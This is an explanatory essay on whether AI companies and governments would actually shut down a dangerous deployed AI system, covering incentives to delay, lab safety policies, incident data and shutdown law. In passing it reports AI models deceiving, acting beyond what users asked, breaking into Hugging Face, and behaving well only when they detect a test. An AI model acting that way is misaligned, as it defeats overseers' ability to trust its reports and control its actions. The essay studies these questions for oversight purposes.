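The losses from a shutdown fall on people the chief executive can name, such as the hospital group's managers and the company's own shareholders, while the benefits are spread across unknown people whom the disaster might have hurt. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, an essay by the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, adds that people who can switch a system off usually work among colleagues whose daily routines depend on it staying on. They know the reasons for leaving it on well,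 but the reason for switching it off is new and confusing, so it is easy to discount.

If shutting down the system prevents harm, there is also no proof that the harm would have happened, so the chief executive may never be able to show critics that the company was right to give up the money.

The decision is harder still because the chief executive has told customers and investors that the system is safe. Withdrawing it now suggests that the company should not have sold it, and may encourage lawsuits over harm the system has already done.

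There is nearly always a reason to wait one more day. Suppose the system has a 1% chance each month of causing a $1 trillion disaster, so each day of delay adds about $330 million in expected harm. If the chief executive thinks there is a 2% chance that tomorrow's tests will reveal a false alarm and save the $50 billion cost of removal, waiting a day is worth about $1 billion, three times the expected harm. But if the real chance is only 0.2%, waiting is worth $100 million and the company should remove the system now. If the chief executive makes the same optimistic guess every morning for 100 days, each delay will look reasonable, but together they will have created about a 3% risk of disaster.

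Newman gives a real example from 2022, when NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a storm approached. Moving it indoors would have delayed the mission, so officials kept studying the forecast and persuaded themselves that the winds would stay within limits. By the time a hurricane was clearly forming, it was too late to move the rocket. It survived and flew the following week, which made leaving it outside look like a better decision than it was.

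### What the Challenger inquiry found

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Newman uses the disaster as an example of leaders who had explicit warnings and declined to delay. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the disaster, gave a more complicated account in its report that June.

The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold. They feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would not work properly, and they recommended a minimum of 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA's booster managers objected strongly. Thiokol's managers then talked privately. One senior executive told the head of engineering to put on his management hat, and the managers withdrew the recommendation.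 The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer, against the views of their engineers.

The engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when normally someone would have had to show that it was safe. They could not, partly because nobody had set out the evidence well. When the commission later compared all the earlier flights, it found that heat had damaged the seals on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all four at 63°F or below.

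Past decisions also influenced the managers. Seals had been damaged on earlier flights that returned safely, and the commission found that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risks apparently because they "got away with it last time". If the managers had called the danger unacceptable in January 1986, they would have had to question their approval of those flights.

The senior officials who gave the final approval did not know that Thiokol had first advised against the launch, because managers one level below them had not passed the warning on. Newman's account is therefore a little unfair to them. NASA had already postponed this flight several times, once because of a faulty hatch and crosswinds, so its leaders could accept a delay when they could see the reason for it. In the invented case, the testers would have to get their warning to the chief executive before middle managers agreed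 to drop it.

### When a rival carries on

Suppose that two companies each run a system with a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and that the two risks are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

If one company removes its system, the chance falls only to 5%. That company loses all of the business, and its rival may pick up many of its customers.

To see why both might carry on, suppose that a disaster would cost each company $200 billion, whichever system caused it. A company that stops alone loses $20 billion of business. If both stop, each loses only $12 billion, because customers who cannot switch to a rival will make do with an older model. These are the expected losses for one of the companies, with invented figures:

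| | Rival keeps running | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps running** | $19.5 billion | $10 billion |
| **Company stops** | $30 billion | $12 billion |

The company loses less by keeping its system running, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same figures, so both keep running their systems and expect to lose $19.5 billion each, although they would lose only $12 billion each if both stopped. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

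Rivalry makes stopping expensive for a company, but stopping still lowers the risk, so "our rivals would carry on anyway" is a weaker excuse than it sounds. In this example, one company stopping alone would remove almost half of the risk. If a disaster would cost the world $1 trillion, that reduction is worth $47.5 billion, more than twice the value of the business the company gives up. Even with ten such companies, if one stopped, the total risk would fall from about 40% to 37%.

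In other conditions, one company stopping can do little or nothing to reduce the total risk. If the rival takes over the customers and its own risk rises to 7% as a result, the total falls only from 9.75% to 7%. If both systems share a flaw that would cause the same disaster through either one, the total risk is 5% whether or not one company stops.

A company can escape the dilemma if its rival agrees to stop too. Under the main proposal in *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer pauses some of its research and development if its model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work, and they all resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds. In one version, only public pressure enforces the pause.

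Some people at AI companies want an agreement to slow development. In July 2026, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the coming growth in AI capabilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for coordination to slow it down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A month earlier, Anthropic had suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development, and said the leading companies would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that Anthropic's proposal did not seem to be a genuine call to slow down, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to keep going at full speed.

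Stopping may also cost less than executives fear. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares, which had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, rose by about 7% when trading opened. Investors may have been reacting to something else, such as rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Anthropic was also postponing future income, whereas the company in the invented case would be giving up income it already has.

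### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. The board had the power to do this, but it reversed its decision under pressure, and Altman had his job back within five days. Newman argues that roughly the same thing would happen if someone tried to shut down a misbehaving AI.

In Newman's reconstruction, three directors had concluded they could not govern Altman, but they lacked the votes to remove him. That changed when a fourth director, the company's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, turned against him, reportedly over a decision to move computing power from safety research to commercial work. The three worried that Sutskever might change his mind, so they acted quickly and in secret. They didn't prepare a convincing explanation or win over the people whose support they needed.

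The people who opposed Altman's removal from OpenAI had a lot to lose. Senior employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at a reported $86 billion, and the deal would probably have collapsed without him. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs.

A reader of Newman's essay replied that he had the lesson backwards. The board did fire Altman, and people supported it at first because they assumed he had done something bad. They turned against the board only when it became clear that it had no real reason. On this view, switching off an AI would work if those responsible had "an actual reason to do it".

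The reply is largely right about this case. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, found in 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety. So the board never asked anyone to weigh a safety warning against their own income, and we can't tell from its failure how employees would have responded to one.

But even when there is a good reason to remove a system, people who would lose money by accepting it have to be persuaded. The testers in the invented case have a reason, but few outsiders could check it. If the company stopped the system overnight, its customers might find the explanation unsatisfying, as OpenAI's employees did with the one they were given.

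Removing a chief executive also differs from removing an AI system. Altman could negotiate for himself, and his employees could follow him to another company. Customers can't take a model with them if the company keeps the only copy of its weights, so a system should be easier to keep out. But it can also be brought back faster. OpenAI's directors had to negotiate a new board before Altman returned, whereas a company that has kept a model's weights can switch it back on in an afternoon. OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o in August 2025 is a closer comparison, and that reversal also took only days.

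In 2023, OpenAI employees threatened to leave unless the board reversed itself, but a company can also lose employees by refusing to slow down. Several of OpenAI's safety leaders left in 2026. When the company paused some of its work that August, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of its researchers would have left without the pause.

### Promises made in advance

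One remedy is to agree, before anyone knows whose product will be affected, on what evidence will justify shutting a system down. This leaves less room for delay, and an executive who follows the agreement can tell angry shareholders that the company had already promised to do so. It works only if the company keeps its promise when that becomes expensive.

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, came close to a promise of this kind. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy set out the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability. Anthropic would pause training if its models became more capable faster than it could put those safeguards in place. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one reader recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound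 the company to the mast. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could not steer toward the singing Sirens.

Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026. According to Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research. The policy adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic gave up the commitment before facing the situation it was worried about.

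What remains depends on competitors. The first two promises below apply to models that could replace all of Anthropic's own researchers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
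| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises would require a delay in the two-company example, where the rival is equally advanced and just as dangerous. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but that leaves the decision to its executives at the time.

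OpenAI makes a firmer promise about new models. In its *Preparedness Framework*, it promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the associated risks. For "Critical" capability, it must have sufficient safeguards even during development. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, since April 2025 OpenAI has allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided the overall risk does not increase.

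In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. It is reasonable to update rules written for much weaker models. But a company free to update old rules can also change rules it finds inconvenient, and outsiders may struggle to tell which it has done. They may also struggle to tell who applies the rules. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI insists that the team still exists.

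Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, requires a safety review before the company launches a model that has reached certain dangerous capability levels. The revision extended such reviews to some large-scale uses inside the company.

All three companies concentrate on what must happen before a model goes into use, but the testers need a promise about a system that customers already have. OpenAI's promise not to "deploy" a model without adequate safeguards could also cover leaving one in service after its safeguards fail, but OpenAI's leaders would decide whether the safeguards had failed. Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models, and explain whether it believes their benefits justify their risks. Its chief executive and the official in charge of the policy make the final judgment. If the case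 for going ahead relies heavily on competitors posing similar risks anyway, the board and an independent trust must also approve it. This process could lead Anthropic to withdraw a model, but the policy sets no procedure for withdrawal and names no finding that would require it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

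OpenAI was giving up a model that it had expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The improvement and the danger may have been closely related. Jain said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour, according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Customers want an agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle, but such an agent may also break a rule that stands in its way.

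The decision is good evidence that a leading company will sometimes act on its own tests, even when the model is commercially attractive and nobody outside the company has been hurt. It was still much easier than removing a system in use. OpenAI gave up potential sales, but no bank had built software around GPT-6.1 Astra and no hospital relied on it, so nobody had to rebuild anything. Customers had begun to receive GPT-6 Astra only that month and could keep using it.

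In the earlier example, growing dependence raised the removal threshold from 0.1% to 5%. A company with these thresholds could cancel every launch with a 1% risk yet keep a deployed system with a 4% risk, without being inconsistent.

A company can stop with even less disruption during training. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. It also introduced an alignment test that can block a model before staff use it, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. Acting this early is valuable because a company's own staff can come to depend on a model long before customers do.

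If a model's weights can be downloaded, the developer may only be able to prevent its use before release. When OpenAI's Sam Altman postponed such a model in 2025, he explained that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back", according to Samaa TV's *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model*.

None of this helps with a danger that appears only after release. The testers in the invented case may have found the danger late because the system behaved well in the company's approval tests.

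### The case for keeping the system running

The people in charge may be right to keep a risky system running. Shutting it down can kill hospital patients or leave people without benefits, and those harms are close to certain, while the system may never cause a disaster.

False alarms are expensive too. Suppose that one warning in ten is correct, that a dangerous system has a 20% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and that each removal costs $50 billion. A company that acted on ten such warnings would spend $500 billion to prevent $200 billion of expected harm. It would break even only if one warning in four were correct. Each false alarm also makes people less likely to believe the next warning, which may be correct.

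The company may also be able to make the system safer without removing it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it needs. That is expensive, but probably much cheaper than losing the product. This argument for keeping the system fails if the system can deceive the monitors, which is close to what the testers fear.

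*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues more broadly that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because AI will bring great benefits, developers can build it safely, and authoritarian states must not build it first. Amodei also thinks that well-made AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. He does want to slow development, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In his view, a careful company at the front can also draw the rest of the industry toward better practices, partly because talented people prefer to work for it.

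Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic's lead encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can set an example without being in the lead.

Amodei's argument is about developing AI as a whole, so someone could accept all of it and still withdraw one dangerous model. But a chief executive might adapt it to the invented case and argue that customers would move to a less careful rival. Sometimes that will be true, and removing the system could then make the world more dangerous. However, executives at every company can believe their rivals are less careful, and if three companies keep risky systems running because each thinks it is the most careful, at least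 two of them are wrong.

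## Who has stopped AI systems so far, and who has the legal power

If a company won't withdraw a dangerous AI system, someone outside the company may have to. In *The Law of Stop*, Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, examines how often anyone stops a harmful AI system and which laws allow it.

### What stopped harmful AI systems

Perez drew on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses that a nonprofit maintains. The May 2026 version listed 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to work out coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. For each incident, the models judged whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, and whether anyone could have stopped it if nobody did. Perez dropped 187 incidents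 in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213:

| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing stopped the system | 972 |
| A company or other private body withdrew or suspended it | 76 |
| A government agency ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A built-in technical cutoff stopped it | 32 |

Nothing stopped the system in about 80% of cases. Of the 241 stops, only 13% came from anything like a kill switch.

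An apology, a lawsuit, a later repair or a withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. For example, a security robot ran into a small child at a California shopping mall in 2016 and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but that did not count as a stop. This line is hard to draw consistently, because Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018 did count, even though it came after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian.

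Of the 972 cases without a stop, 340 had one available that nobody used. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but 506 lacked the legal authority and 126 lacked the technology. COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, is an example of missing authority. American courts used it for years in bail and sentencing decisions, although critics had documented its errors and racial skew. The courts needed no new technology to stop using it, but no institution had the job of reviewing or suspending it.

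### Why the pattern reverses for AI agents

The results look very different for agents. Perez counts self-driving cars and patrolling robots as agents, along with software, but not automatic emergency braking. The figures below come from Perez, some of them by subtraction:

| Kind of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
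| Tools that are not agents | 883 | 155 (18%) | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 210 | 48 (23%) | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agents | 120 | 38 (32%) | 47 | 5 | 30 |

For tools, the missing element was usually authority. A biased scoring program does its damage slowly, and whoever controls it can switch it off, but someone has to be able to make them do it. For agents, technology was missing six times as often as authority. A legal order can't stop a car that is about to hit someone. Stopping it requires a mechanism that detects the danger in time, and in many of these cases nobody had built one.

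This reversal may not apply to the invented system, which is an agent but works through software. Of the 30 agents that lacked the technology needed to stop them, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and only six were software agents. The company in the invented case can already cut off its customers.

People also stopped agents more often than tools, even after Perez accounts for the type of harm. Perez can't tell whether institutions are warier of autonomous machines or the machines are more dangerous. Licensing may partly explain the difference. Driverless cars need permits, which a regulator can suspend without waiting for a new law, as California did with Pony.ai in 2021 and with Cruise in 2023 after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. If licensing does matter, requiring permits for other agents might lead regulators to stop them more often.

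In the table, 47 of the 82 agents that nobody stopped (57%) had a working switch, so building more switches would not have helped in those cases. Among tools that nobody stopped, 26% had one.

### How far to trust the counts

The two models agreed on what stopped a system in 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop had been available in only 60%. Adjusted for chance agreement, the scores were 0.46 and 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing. The adjustment lowers scores sharply when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. Still, the second score is low, and Perez resolved many of the disputed cases by assuming that a stop had been available, so the count of 47 unused stops could be too high.

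Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 incidents that the two had coded the same way, mostly harder ones, and changed the coding of five.

The finding that nothing stopped most of these systems is fairly safe, since the share without a stop was 83% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically. The finding that legal authority was usually what was missing is weaker, because it depends on a rule about deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through online platforms. The rule treats all such cases as lacking legal authority because victims mainly need a right to have the material removed. But platforms also can't reliably screen out this material in advance, so someone could reasonably call the gap technical. Both models cited the rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 counted as technical, the legal share of the gaps would fall from 80% to 41%.

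A catalogue of failures also overstates how often attempts to stop AI systems fail. If an engineer notices a fault and switches a system off before anyone is harmed, there may be nothing to report. The database does include some near misses, but Perez doesn't know how many. Most of its incidents are recent and highly visible, with a median date in 2024.

The larger problem is that the system in the invented case has caused no harm yet, so it wouldn't be in the database. People usually stopped the systems in the database after someone had seen the harm. Perez's study therefore gives little idea of how often anyone acts on a warning alone.

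### Four questions about any stop

Perez asks four questions about any way of stopping a machine. They are easy to answer for an escalator and hard for the invented system:

| Question | Escalator | Invented system |
|---|---|---|
| What can be stopped, and at what risk? | The whole machine, at once and fairly safely | The model, but not instructions it has already sent; patients may suffer |
| Who may stop it? | Anyone present | The company, each customer for its own use, and perhaps a regulator |
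| What evidence justifies a stop? | A hazard that anyone can see | Test results that the company's own staff dispute |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Everyone's | Mostly the company's |

Even when the answer is easy, people may not act. In February 2026, an escalator at a station near Boston caught a man's shirt, which tightened around his throat. Passengers walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. This is weak evidence, from one case, that people are more likely to use a stop control if someone has recently told them that they may.

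In the invented case, the answers to the four questions point to different people. The testers know what the tests found but can't order a stop. The hospital group can stop its own use but hasn't seen the evidence. A regulator might have the authority to order a stop, but it would depend on the company to share the results and carry out the order.

### What the law allows in Europe and Asia

Perez also examined 40 sets of rules for AI, including laws, treaties, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or be able to stop it, and some of the laws in the survey were not yet in force.

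Only three of the seven laws can be used to act on a system while it runs: the European Union's AI Act, the older of South Korea's two laws and Vietnam's law. The others apply to a service or a customer's use of it. For example, Chinese regulators can suspend a chatbot service whose provider refuses to correct a violation. In California, a developer must revoke a customer's licence if the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated.

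The European rules are the most detailed, and they divide the job among several parties:

| Article of the EU AI Act | Who acts | When | What they must or may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | The developer | Before selling a high-risk system | Must build in a way for human overseers to stop it safely |
| 20 | The developer | It has reason to think that a high-risk system breaks the Act | Must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it |
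| 26(5) | The organisation using the system | It has reason to think that normal use of a high-risk system presents a risk | Must suspend its own use and tell the developer and the authorities |
| 79 | A national authority | It finds that a risky system breaks the Act | Must order a correction, withdrawal or recall within 15 working days at most, and must step in itself if the company doesn't comply |
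| 81 | Other EU countries | The EU accepts that such a measure was justified | Must restrict the system too |
| 82 | A national authority | A high-risk system obeys the Act but is still dangerous | Must require the company to remove the risk |
| 93 | The European Commission | A general-purpose model needs restricting | May require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it |

A developer that ignores the Commission's demand under Article 93 faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of these articles lets an authority itself use the stop button that Article 14 requires. But the Act's definition of a recall includes taking a system out of service or disabling it, so an authority can stop a running system by ordering the company to recall it.

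Suppose the benefits office in the invented case is in the EU. Its use of the system would probably count as high-risk, but the freight firm's route planning probably would not. The office must suspend its use if it has reason to think there is a risk, but it gets most of its information about the system from the company, and the testers' findings are confidential. The company must act if it has reason to think the system violates the Act, and it makes that judgment itself. Neither duty takes effect if the executives honestly believe the testers are wrong.

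Article 82 is closer to what the testers feared, because it covers systems that are dangerous even if they break no rule. But a national authority would have to learn of the danger, evaluate the system and consult other public bodies before it could act. The Act also sets up a panel of independent scientists, who can alert the Commission's AI Office if they suspect a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The panel can't compel a company to open its model for inspection, although the Commission can.

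South Korea's older law gives the most direct emergency power. The head of any central government agency can ask for an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. However, the government can only recommend that companies build a way to shut their systems down. Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because every agency has it and none is responsible for preparing to use it. Under the newer law, in force since January 2026, a minister can order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

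Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility most clearly. After a serious incident, developers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and officials can require a suspension or recall where necessary. For systems that were already running when the law took effect, a temporary rule also lets officials demand a stop before any incident if they determine that the system risks causing serious harm. This rule would suit the testers, but it lasts only a year, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance.

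### What the law allows in the United States

Perez found no American law written for AI that gives anyone the power to halt a running system. Executive Order 14,409, from early June 2026, directs officials to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could show the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. California's SB 53 and a similar New York law provide for incident reports, but neither lets the officials who receive them stop the model.

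Two members of the US House of Representatives, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). It would also allow the Department of Homeland Security to intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend (Rozen, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026).

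That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It probably would not cover the invented system, because officials could issue an order only after an incident, and the testers want to prevent the first one. If the system later did something dangerous, the bill would partly solve the problem of authority. It would also require the company to preserve the model's weights, which would help investigators but also allow the system to be restarted.

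In early October, the bill was with a House subcommittee and had not passed. AI executives signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September. It recommends internal controls and outside audits but, according to Perez, does not mention halting an AI system.

The government has been able to act without a dedicated law. Officials have used procurement rules, as in the Pentagon's removal of Claude, and in June 2026 they used export controls.

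### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Its filters sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order*. Anthropic had no way to separate its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

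| Date in June and July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues the order, and Anthropic withdraws both models worldwide |
| 26 June | The government loosens the restrictions on Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The Commerce Department relied on export controls, which restrict what foreigners can buy or use. *US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos* points out that earlier controls had dealt mostly with chips and other computing equipment, while this one applied to the models themselves. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation and says that companies now need to consider whether to check their users' nationality. If they do, a future order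 of this kind could cut off only foreigners, which would give foreign hospitals and banks a reason not to depend on an American model.

The government's stated concern was the method of getting around Fable's safeguards, so it feared misuse by people rather than a model escaping control. If the method worked widely, anyone could have used Fable to find weaknesses in software or get help with dangerous biology, and more people would have had the chance each day the model stayed online.

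Anthropic complied at once but said the government was mistaken. The company argued that other public models could do the same things, in which case withdrawing Fable would have done little to stop an attacker. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Outsiders can't easily judge who was right because the government published neither the order nor any specific national-security finding. Anthropic's response partly supports both sides. The filter it trained shows there was something to fix, but the work took less than three weeks, which suggests the fault was limited. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* describes a gradual return across the company's platforms after it worked with regulators on the filter.

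The government also obtained promises. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to find and deal with security risks, and to help write standards for later models. These are sensible commitments for an AI company, but a company losing revenue every day may also agree to things that have little to do with the original danger.

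The episode shows how quickly a government can remove a model when one company hosts it. Officials didn't need an incident, a vote in Congress or new technology. But Fable was too new to be an embedded system. If the same order had come two years later, the hospital group in the invented case would have lost its referral system on a Friday evening.

### Whether officials would misuse the power

The main objection to giving officials strong powers to stop AI systems is that they might use those powers without good evidence or for purposes other than safety. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, complains that the AI Kill Switch Act would let the government shut down AI technology "on a whim". Officials could threaten a company that had criticised them, or favour its competitors. The threat alone might be enough to make a company comply, since few could afford to lose their main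 product for a month while they disputed the shutdown.

The June order gives this objection some support. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) stresses that the government lifted the controls without ever explaining them, and that they came after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal judge later found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism in that dispute, so it is reasonable to wonder whether the June order had a similar motive.

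However, the evidence for such a motive is thin. The government named a technical weakness and lifted the controls soon after Anthropic fixed it. In the same month it asked OpenAI to delay the release of GPT-5.6, and Perez reports that OpenAI complied under protest. Officials who simply wanted to hurt Anthropic would have had little reason to hold back its main competitor. But nobody outside the government can rule out a bad motive, and that doubt is harmful even if the order was justified, because if people come to see shutdown orders as political, they will be less likely to trust the next one.

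Refusing to pass a stopping law would not prevent this kind of misuse, because the June order didn't depend on one. Officials used a power that Congress had created for other purposes, with no published standard of evidence and no published conditions for the models' return. A law written for AI could add such limits. Perez proposes several for an emergency power to stop agents, and the AI Kill Switch Act contains some of them:

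| | June 2026 order | AI Kill Switch Act | Perez's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| When officials could act | No published standard | After a defined incident | When necessary to avert serious, imminent harm |
| Review | No published procedure | Company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and get a decision within five days; it can also go to a federal appeals court | Prompt review for those affected |
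| Time limit | None published | None | A short period, renewable only if officials show again that the stop is necessary |
| Conditions for restarting | Agreed with the company afterwards | None | Stated in the order, along with who decides if the company has met them |

Perez would also require each order to give reasons, name the activity to be stopped and limit the disruption to other users. In the invented case, officials might have to stop the system from running code at the bank while letting it keep sorting referrals until the hospital group had a replacement.

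Fast review matters because a company can suffer most of the damage before a court hears the case. The June controls lasted 18 days. Under the bill's timetable, Anthropic could have had an official answer after about a week, but a court might not have ruled until the models were back. The bill would keep the order in force during the review, which is necessary if the danger is real but would prolong the damage from a mistaken order.

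A time limit also reduces the cost of a mistake. Suppose a wrongful stop costs customers $100 million a day. A 14-day order would cost them $1.4 billion before officials had to justify it again, while a six-month order would cost them about $18 billion.

Courts have struggled to control longer stops. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government banned deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the ban because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government withdrew the ban and issued another with the same effect. The judge ruled that this was contempt of court, but an appeals court disagreed because the earlier ruling had blocked only the first ban. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A court can therefore find an order unjustified without preventing most of the economic damage,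 and a regulator that loses once in court may still be able to continue a removal.

Aviation is a better model for restarting. In March 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX had killed everyone aboard, China, the European Union and the United States grounded the aircraft within three days of one another. The American order set no date for its return. In November 2020 regulators let the aircraft fly again, but each plane had to stay on the ground until its airline had made specified corrections.

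Under Perez's time limits, a system comes back when the order expires unless officials act, whereas under the restart conditions it stays off until the company shows that it has fixed the danger. Officials can use both, first issuing a short emergency order based on limited evidence and then a longer one that needs stronger evidence and sets conditions for a restart. The second stage would be difficult for the invented system. Boeing could change a known piece of software, but the testers found that this system behaves well when it detects a test, so passing another test would be weak evidence that the company had fixed it.

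Secrecy is harder to deal with. The government may have had good reason not to publish its evidence in June, since a full account of the method could have taught people to use it. The testers in the invented case have a similar reason to keep quiet. But officials could show such evidence privately to a judge or to independent experts, who could say publicly whether it supported the order. Perez wants outside evaluators to have a legal right to inspect models, dispute a company's findings and get an answer from the regulator. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, but the promise is voluntary.

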